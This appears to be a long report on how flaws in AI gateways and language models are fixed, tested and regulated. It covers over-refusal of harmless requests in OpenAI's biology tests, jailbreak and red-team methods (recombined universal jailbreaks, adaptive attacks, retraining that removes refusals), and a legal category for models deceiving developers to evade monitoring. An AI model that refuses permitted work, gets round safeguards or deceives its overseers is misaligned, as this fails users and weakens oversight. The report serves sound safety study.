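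Researchers at the security company TrendAI examined the patch for a LiteLLM flaw they had reported and bypassed it in less than a second, according to the Swedish electronics news site etn.se. The project's version history showed that its developers had used AI to write the patch. TrendAI also checked 4,459 LiteLLM installations reachable over the internet and found that 65%, or about 2,900, ran versions older than the one with the fix. The remaining 1,560 or so were not fully protected either, because the fix was incomplete.

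The 65% may overstate how many installations have this flaw, since versions before 1.74.2 are older than the fix but don't contain the flaw. etn.se also doesn't say when TrendAI did the scan, and the figure would be much more significant six months after the patch than one week after it. Still, TrendAI's decoy servers recorded attackers trying to use the flaw to steal cloud credentials, and CISA added it to the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. If the flaw counts as giving total control, CISA's new rules would give a US federal agency with an exposed gateway three days to fix it and would also require the agency to look for signs of a break-in.

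TrendAI blamed the failed patch on language models' tendency to use common, well-documented remedies, which can stop one attack without fixing the underlying vulnerability. A single case doesn't show that AI writes worse patches than people. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) reports that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later found to be broken rose about eightfold in 2026. Careless use of AI could explain some of that increase, but so could a growing number of people and AI tools checking patches for mistakes.

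Some weaknesses remain even when the operator installs every patch. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 public LiteLLM gateways by the security company Wiz. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. Anyone can exploit a flaw on such a gateway that would otherwise require a valid key, and updating the software may not help if the operator never sets a secret key. Wiz also found that an attacker could run code on the server through a feature that lets customers write their own guardrails, or safety checks. *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports Wiz's view that companies should protect these gateways like their most important systems.

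### When the update is the attack

Installing updates automatically speeds up patching, but it can also install malicious code. On 21 October 2026 an attacker took over LiteLLM's release process and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version was available from PyPI, the main source of Python software, for 104 minutes. Another official channel offered it for 154 minutes, under labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" that many systems follow automatically.

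LiteLLM has about 23 million downloads a week. At that rate, it would have had about 240,000 in the 104 minutes the bad release was available, though many would have been of older versions. Operators who had set their systems to install a specific older version were safe. Those who installed the bad release had to replace every password and key it might have stolen, because any stolen ones would still work after they went back to a clean version.

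Help Net Security reports that the attacker seems to have got in through LiteLLM's own internal gateway, which the company suspects was exposed to a recently patched vulnerability. If so, LiteLLM's delay in patching its gateway allowed the attacker to release a malicious update to its users. An operator who waits 24 hours before installing any new release would have avoided this one, and could still install a real fix within a three-day deadline.

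### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

LiteLLM's users can at least check a version number and download a replacement. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish corrected weights, but the copies people have already downloaded don't depend on the developer, and a computer can run one for years without an internet connection. Sidhpurwala and colleagues explain that a general-purpose library such as PyTorch loads the weights. The library's maintainers can fix its bugs, but the library doesn't check the weights for flaws.

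In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights publicly, and other people quickly passed them on through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete those already on people's own machines.

People who download a model may train it further for a particular job, combine it with another, or compress it to run on a laptop. These derived models can inherit a flaw from the original, and the developer's corrected file doesn't repair them. To fix a derived model, its maker would have to start again from the corrected version, but the maker may no longer be maintaining it.

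A stored weight change of the kind used in weight editing might partially repair a derived model. A user could add it without repeating all the training, but would have to choose to do so.

The main difficulty with deliberate misuse is that someone who wants help with a weapon can keep the flawed version and skip the separate classifier that the developer recommends. Further training can also remove the model's refusals or restore abilities that unlearning had apparently removed.

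People who run a model are more likely to install a fix when the flaw harms them. A company whose assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails has a good reason to install a version that resists them. A corrected release can do a lot to reduce prompt injection, accidental leaks or flattery, provided users hear about it and the new version suits their work.

### What a developer can do after release

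Besides publishing corrected weights, a developer can ask the websites that host the model to remove the flawed version or put a warning on it. This makes the flawed version harder to find and stops people from downloading it by accident. The hosts would have to search separately for derived models, whose names may not mention the original. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can replace it or add a classifier, which protects everyone who uses the model through that company but doesn't affect copies elsewhere.

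A warning only works if users know which model they have and who is responsible for it. In a 2024 paper, Sidhpurwala and colleagues saw no established process for managing publicly available models over their lifetime, or for deciding who was responsible for problems that appeared later. FLARE-AI has since made reports easier to send, but there may be no one to receive them if the person who published a derived model two years ago has stopped maintaining it.

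They also point out that safety problems can develop after release. A software vulnerability is present from the start, but as expectations change, people may come to regard a model's unchanged behaviour as harmful. A developer can adjust a hosted model to meet a new standard, while an open-weight model continues to reflect the standard at the time of its release unless its users change it.

### Safeguards that survive modification

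Developers can do little to fix an open-weight model after release, so the decisions they make beforehand matter much more than they do for a hosted one. One option is to offer the model only as a hosted service for the first few months. Users would find some of its flaws while the developer could still correct them, and the developer could then publish the weights.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In August 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could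 withstand. The filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

This is strong evidence that adding knowledge a model never learned is harder than recovering knowledge it learned and then suppressed. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a person with the right documents might get help interpreting them. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't repair a model that is already public. And it suits a body of specialised knowledge better than a general skill such as programming, which is useful for both attacking and defending computers.

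The 2026 studies of unlearning and weight editing, which are methods that work on finished models, gave mixed results. A developer can claim only that such a safeguard resisted a certain amount of retraining by certain testers. Someone with more time or better data may still be able to undo it.

A developer can avoid relying on safeguards by testing how dangerous the model would be without them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these did not reach its "High" level of risk. For an open-weight model, this test is more relevant than counting how often the original refuses, because it measures what the model could do after an attacker removed the refusals. The result can go out of date, however, because training methods improve after a release and attackers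 can apply the new ones to the old weights.

### The case for open release

Open weights also let outsiders make repairs that would otherwise not happen. In February 2025 Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission or help, and it published the new weights so that others could use them. A customer who objects to the behaviour of a hosted model can only complain or switch to another one. But someone could also take an open model that refuses to discuss nerve agents and retrain it to discuss them.

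Much of the research on repairs, including PatchBench and most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, also depends on open weights. Outsiders could not have run these experiments on a model they could reach only through a company's website. They can also check a repair to an open-weight model themselves, whereas almost all the evidence that OpenAI's mental health update worked comes from OpenAI.

Users with their own copies don't depend on the developer to keep a service running, either. An open-weight model would have kept working through a suspension like Fable 5's. A hospital with its own copy could have added a filter, continued its work and decided when to install a new version. An attacker's copy would have kept working too, which would have been dangerous if the flaw had been serious.

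Each argument is strongest for a different kind of model. If a model would do little harm even with every safeguard removed, a recall would prevent little, and it helps that thousands of users can find and repair its flaws. If the model without safeguards could give real help with a biological weapon, a repair that reaches 99% of copies may still miss the copy an attacker uses.

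## Testing a fix, and why flaws return

A fix can reach every copy of a model and still not work. Repeating the attack once is usually enough to test a fix for a software bug, but a language model's output is partly random, so one attempt can't show that the flaw is gone. The developer can only estimate how often the flaw still appears, and then has to decide what rate is low enough.

### From the reported attack to live traffic

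The first check is to repeat the reported attack many times on the repaired system. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, using the best universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found. It tested the jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the model may take hundreds of actions. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83% of the tasks, almost as many as it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10%, and after OpenAI added more mitigations, it solved none.

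That result covers one attack. The developer also needs to try variants with other wordings, languages and aims, preferably ones the people who built the fix have not seen. It then tests harmless requests that resemble the attack, because a system that refused everything would pass the first two checks.

Next, outsiders try to break the fix. Four private testing organisations attacked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. Unlike real attackers, they could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt and read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. This access helps testers find weak points quickly, but makes their successes a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker would achieve. OpenAI says it mitigated everything the four organisations found before launch.

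Finally, the developer watches real use, which always includes requests that nobody thought to test. OpenAI begins this before release by having the new model write the last reply in past conversations with the previous model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used this method to predict that sexual content that breaks its rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Changes this small are hard to detect. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Anthropic's routing error, a developer would need about 200,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise in sexual content.

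### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a developer tries a jailbreak 300 times on the repaired model and it never works. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

With *p* at 1%, this is about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit, so it would take about 3,000 failed attacks to lower the limit to 0.1%.

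An attacker can do a lot with a success rate of 1%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and in 300 attempts it is 95%. Anthropic's claim that its Fable 5 classifier blocks a technique in over 99% of cases is compatible with a rate only just below this. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts its 0% is based on, so the true rate could be well above zero.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Counting near-duplicate prompts as separate trials makes a repair look safer than it is. For example, a developer's 300 test prompts may be 30 prompts, each in ten similar wordings. If all ten wordings of a prompt always succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit is about 9.5% instead of 1%.

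Dependence between attempts can raise or lower the attacker's chance of success. If 1% of prompts always succeed and the rest always fail, sending one randomly chosen prompt 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of success. But attackers can learn from each refusal. If the success rate rises steadily from 1% to 5% over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A developer who closes the account after ten attempts at 1% each would limit the attacker's chance to about 10%.

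### Blocking the wording but not the flaw

A model trained on one reported example may learn to recognise the example's wording instead of its purpose. *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* describes this problem from the experience of the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world and reported biased answers to several AI companies. The companies often corrected the problem quickly, sometimes within minutes, but changing a few words in the prompt would bring it back. Users who tried the published example then concluded that the original answer had been a fluke. This is one organisation's experience, reported without counts or model names.

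OpenAI tests each new model against known prompt injection attacks, with 1 as a perfect score. It has added stronger attacks that use largely the same format.

| Attacks hidden in | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services (original attacks) | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search results and function calls (stronger attacks) | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | Not given | 0.910 |

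On the original attacks alone, GPT-5.2 seems to have nearly solved the problem, but it scored only 0.568 on the stronger ones. Some of the difference may be because the two sets of attacks reach the model through different tools.

*aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of model safety, security and privacy, shows a similar pattern across companies. It scores models out of 100 for resisting a fixed set of jailbreaks and for resisting PAIR, a method that adapts to the model's answers.

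| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 68.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.1 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |

By Grok 4, the static jailbreaks had almost stopped working, but the adaptive attack still usually succeeded. Claude 4.5's score shows that developers can also make progress against at least this adaptive attack. These results compare whole models, so they can't show whether a particular repair worked. That would require testing a flaw with a known repair date, along with new variants of it, on every later version. The research on memorised training data in ChatGPT comes close, since new attacks recovered such data two years after the first report, but it did not follow one repair across versions.

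### Repairs that undo other repairs

A flaw can also come back after a successful fix. GDELT found that fixing one bias often undid the fix for another, and that routine updates could do the same. A model might show less and less gender bias for a while, then suddenly show more than ever a few weeks later. A company that tested the model only once, before adopting it, would not notice. GDELT recommends that companies test for known biases daily or weekly. A developer could do the equivalent by keeping every reported attack, with its variants, and running the whole collection before each release. This takes more work than rerunning software tests, because each attack has to be tried hundreds of times and a person or an automated system has to judge the answers.

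Excessive refusal is the other common regression. OpenAI's biology tests, which it runs on the model without the surrounding classifiers, show how the two kinds of mistake can move in opposite directions:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests | 10.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe answers to requests with both good and bad uses | 7.9% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
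| Refusals of harmless requests | 15.2% | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. OpenAI had almost eliminated those refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol, but this came with what it calls "a slight safety regression" from GPT-5.5. If a developer published only the first row, GPT-5.4 would look like the best of the four.

The trade-off may be acceptable if other layers of the system catch the extra unsafe answers. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but admits that they can also hinder harmless users. Because a change to one layer can hide a regression in another, a developer has to test the whole system as well as the model.

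A single summary score can also hide regressions. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures a "resilience gap", the difference between the share of safe answers in ordinary use and the share under well-known attacks. A system with 98% safe answers in ordinary use and 80% under attack has a gap of 18 points. If an update lowers the first figure to 90% and doesn't change the second, the gap shrinks to 10 points even though the system has become less safe, so the gap is useful only alongside both figures.

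### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI built the attacks for its July 2026 comparison by breaking known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombining them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A computer put together 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. The researchers ran all 1,500 against each model, using requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks.

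Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped it for that model and subject if it worked on fewer than four. The remaining combinations had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, then on at least 75% of the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it passed the last stage for at least one subject.

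| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the tester's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones, so an attacker with some experience would probably need very few attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's summary for the public, says that an attack that worked on Grok in every subject cost $58. The technical report doesn't support this, since it found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

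The counts are probably too low. Three automated evaluators judged the answers, and in a check against human labels they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% threshold.

The researchers also tested the previous model, Grok 4.3. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Whatever SpaceXAI changed seems to have protected the model in biology but left it open to the same techniques in the other subjects.

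The $14,200 figure is a statistical limit based on the same reasoning as the 300 failed attacks. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would work. Timm and colleagues converted this percentage into a minimum cost. They give the same limit for both models in every subject, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. Because the limit reflects how far FAR.AI searched, it can't be used to judge whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

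### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, although OpenAI made improvements in between. AISI often needed only hours to develop one. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. These details come from OpenAI, and AISI's blog had no separate post about the findings as of 26 October 2026.

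The two results are compatible because the tests were very different. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and sent them as any customer could, without changing them in response to the answers. It left out adaptive methods because they cost too much to run at this scale. One of these is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI announced in February 2026 as an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt, while FAR.AI's attacker had neither advantage. The private testers could also see the classifiers' labels.

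The tasks also differed. FAR.AI asked for written answers, whereas AISI also had the model work as an agent. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher who has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as one that supports a harmful process over many interactions. FAR.AI instead defines it as one that succeeds on many separate requests.

Timing may also have played a part. OpenAI said on 9 July that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, so it may have faced stronger safeguards than AISI did. But AISI expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked the reported examples but not all jailbreaks of that kind. Gleave, who worked on FAR.AI's comparison, accepts that its result does not make GPT-5.6 Sol secure.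 Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a universal jailbreak of the model in August as evidence that even the most advanced models remain vulnerable.

Much the same happened with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but AISI developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

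### Search cost as a measure of repair

If "fixed" means that nobody can find a universal jailbreak, neither Grok 4.5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol is fixed. That definition puts a model that FAR.AI could break for $58 in the same category as one that withstood all 1,500 of its attacks, and it would also hide most of the recent progress. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes how AISI, reviewing its tests in December 2025, could still get past the safeguards of every system, but universal jailbreaks had become harder to find.

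Search cost can measure this kind of progress. In simplified form, it is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

where a candidate is a possible jailbreak. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, the attacker makes an average of 20 attempts to judge a candidate, and one candidate in 200 works. On average, the attacker will spend $200 to find a jailbreak. If a repair blocks nine-tenths of the candidates that used to work, the cost rises to $2,000. The flaw is still open, but fewer people will have the money or patience to find it, and the developer has more time to notice them trying.

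Timm and colleagues also adjust for jailbreaks that resemble each other. If *n* equally effective jailbreaks each share a proportion *ρ* of their components with each of the others, they count as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

distinct ones. Ten jailbreaks with half their components in common count as about 1.8. This matters for repair too, because one good fix might block all ten, whereas ten unrelated jailbreaks could need ten fixes.

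The dollar figures depend heavily on how the researchers calculate them. Dividing their spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, which makes cyber the model's weakest subject. The method that adjusts for similar jailbreaks gives $206, the highest of the four subjects in which random search found any. The figures also depend on the assumed attacker. One who screens candidates cheaply before testing them fully would spend a median of $164 per subject on Grok 4.5 and $393 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with $925 and about $3,300 without the screening. The models ranked in the same order in every variation that Timm and colleagues tried, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single price.

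A developer could use search cost to judge a fix by running the same search, with the same budget, before and after. It would have to hold the price per attempt constant, because otherwise doubling the model's price would double the search cost without making the model safer. It would also need to count skilled labour, which FAR.AI's prices exclude and which probably made up most of the cost of AISI's six-hour search. The result would apply only while the jailbreak stayed private, because once someone posts it online, other attackers can find it for free.

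## Deadlines in law and company policy

A reporting deadline limits how long a developer can wait before telling the authorities about an incident, while a repair deadline limits how long a flaw can stay open. A developer can meet one deadline and miss the other, for example by reporting on time but leaving the flaw in place for months. For conventional software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines, and CISA's BOD 26-04 sets repair deadlines for US federal agencies. The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York set no fixed deadline for repairing a flawed model.

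| Rule | Reporting deadline | Repair deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No fixed time, but the European Commission can request action | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None | Yes, for companies that signed it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Immediately", with no number of days | Postponed |
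| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | None | None | Yes, but companies take part voluntarily |

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, the experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

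Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets specific deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
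| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day limit also applies if there is reason to suspect that the model caused the disruption. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the two-day and five-day limits to the Act, but for general-purpose models they come from the Code.

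After the first report, a company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the root cause and any corrective action. A company that took six months to finish a repair would send about six updates without missing a deadline, though having to explain the unfinished repair every four weeks may still put some pressure on it.

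Companies may hesitate to report an incident if they expect the report to count against them. The Code therefore states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. The Code also calls for companies to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because evidence is easily lost before they notice an incident.

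### The Commission's power to demand a repair

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to intervene directly. Under the text on its *Article 93* page, it can request that a company mitigate a risk, restrict the sale of a model, or withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall doesn't mention an evaluation, but every request under the article has to be necessary and appropriate.

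Under Article 101, if a company doesn't comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The article doesn't specify a number of days for any of these steps. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A repair date could become binding this way, but only for that company and that risk. By contrast, when the Commission asks a company for documents, it must state a deadline, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

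A recall would work much better for a hosted model than for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules cover the finished product, whereas the duties described above cover the model inside it. If a company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the company is responsible for the tool and OpenAI for the model, so one failure could eventually require a report from each.

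Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers incident reports for high-risk systems. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on that article. It noted that the guidance does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models, so the guidance does not apply to a chatbot's underlying model.

Article 20, which applies to high-risk systems, is the closest thing in the Act to a general repair deadline. If a system doesn't comply with the Act, its provider must "immediately" take corrective action, which can mean fixing, disabling, withdrawing or recalling it. But a company that starts work at once and finishes four months later could argue that it complied.

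The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Article 73* page still shows the original start date for incident reporting, 2 August 2026. Even if that date formally stands, Article 73 can have little effect before the rules for high-risk systems begin.

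### California and New York

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

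- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

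A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

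New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses the same definitions but a different reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they either determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. A company that needs two weeks to confirm its suspicions could argue in California that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended, but that argument would be much weaker in New York. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in.

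In both states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may send corrections later, so they don't need a complete account before the first report.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers of the models these laws cover must also report. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

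The public will learn little about repair times from the reports. Both states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The Department of Financial Services will run New York's scheme, and the act lets the department's office consider requiring information about what happens after an incident, which could eventually include the date of a repair.

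Two other parts of SB 53 affect repairs. If an employee uses the anonymous channel the law requires to warn a large developer about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, the company must update that employee every month on its investigation and what it has done. It can, however, report every month that it is still working on the problem. The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. Retraining the weights to remove a flaw could trigger this duty, but adding a separate classifier probably would not, which could give developers a small extra reason to prefer a classifier.

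### Whether a researcher's jailbreak counts

A developer generally doesn't have to file an incident report for a jailbreak that a researcher reports privately and nobody uses to cause harm. The AI Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or another listed harm. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the reporting criteria unclear, so companies have some discretion in borderline cases, but a jailbreak that has harmed nobody is probably not a borderline case.

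Under California and New York law, an incident must cause actual harm to be reportable unless it involves a model deceiving its developer. A jailbreak that causes no harm normally doesn't qualify, because it involves a person deceiving the model. A researcher could still report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public but is only required to review those from developers.

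Even a jailbreak that leads to serious harm may fall outside the state laws. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to plan a cyberattack on a water company, but personally checks and runs each step, the cyberattack part of the definition doesn't cover it because the attack has plenty of human oversight. But expert-level help with a biological weapon counts whether or not a person supervises the model.

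The state laws also exclude information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's draft severity scale has a similar exclusion, but it counts other AI models as sources. If five competing chatbots explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but no website does, a jailbreak that gets the same explanation from another model might be minor on a scale like Anthropic's and still create a catastrophic risk under the state laws.

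The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's for harm without an attacker. A user's death after a mental health crisis involving a flattering chatbot, as in the ChatGPT cases, could count in the EU if the model indirectly led to it. It probably wouldn't count in California, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

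Two of the EU's other rules could apply to a jailbreak before it does any damage. Companies that signed the Code must keep assessing a model's risks after release, and in some circumstances must repeat the full assessment and report to the AI Office. A universal jailbreak could undermine the original assessment badly enough to require this. The Commission can also request mitigation under Article 93 because of a risk alone. In the United States, the government responded to a harmless jailbreak by imposing export controls on Fable 5, using a power that wasn't designed for jailbreaks.

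### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with flaws that AI can find in other software. It required the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, by 2 July. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those it finds, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

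A bug in the LiteLLM gateway would fit this description. A jailbreak would fit only if officials counted it as a software vulnerability. The order doesn't provide for the published repair times that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a clearing house. It sets no repair deadline either, although it gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on defending federal systems. BOD 26-04 followed eight days later.

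The order could have more influence on model flaws before release. It calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. If officials found a jailbreak in that time, the developer could fix it before the public had access. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

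### Company promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety rules in a "frontier AI framework". This document must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks, including how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The requirement should apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which all exceed the revenue threshold if affiliated companies are counted. New York will require the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same subjects. Neither law specifies how quickly a developer must respond.

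A company that sets a specific deadline in its framework risks a fine if it misses it, because both states can penalize a company for breaking its own rules. The violation is easy to prove if the company promises to block severe jailbreaks within seven days and takes ten, but if it only promises to act promptly, the attorney general has to argue about what "promptly" means. The penalty was presumably meant to make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to make vague ones. A company can later change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

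In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a flexible standard for models that needed stronger safeguards. The company had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to stop them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This standard required faster repairs for more dangerous flaws, but outsiders could hardly check whether Anthropic met it without knowing how often people were attacking the model and what they obtained. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

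It later promised to start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks once it has confirmed their severity. That promise is clearer about when work begins but includes no deadline for finishing the repair.

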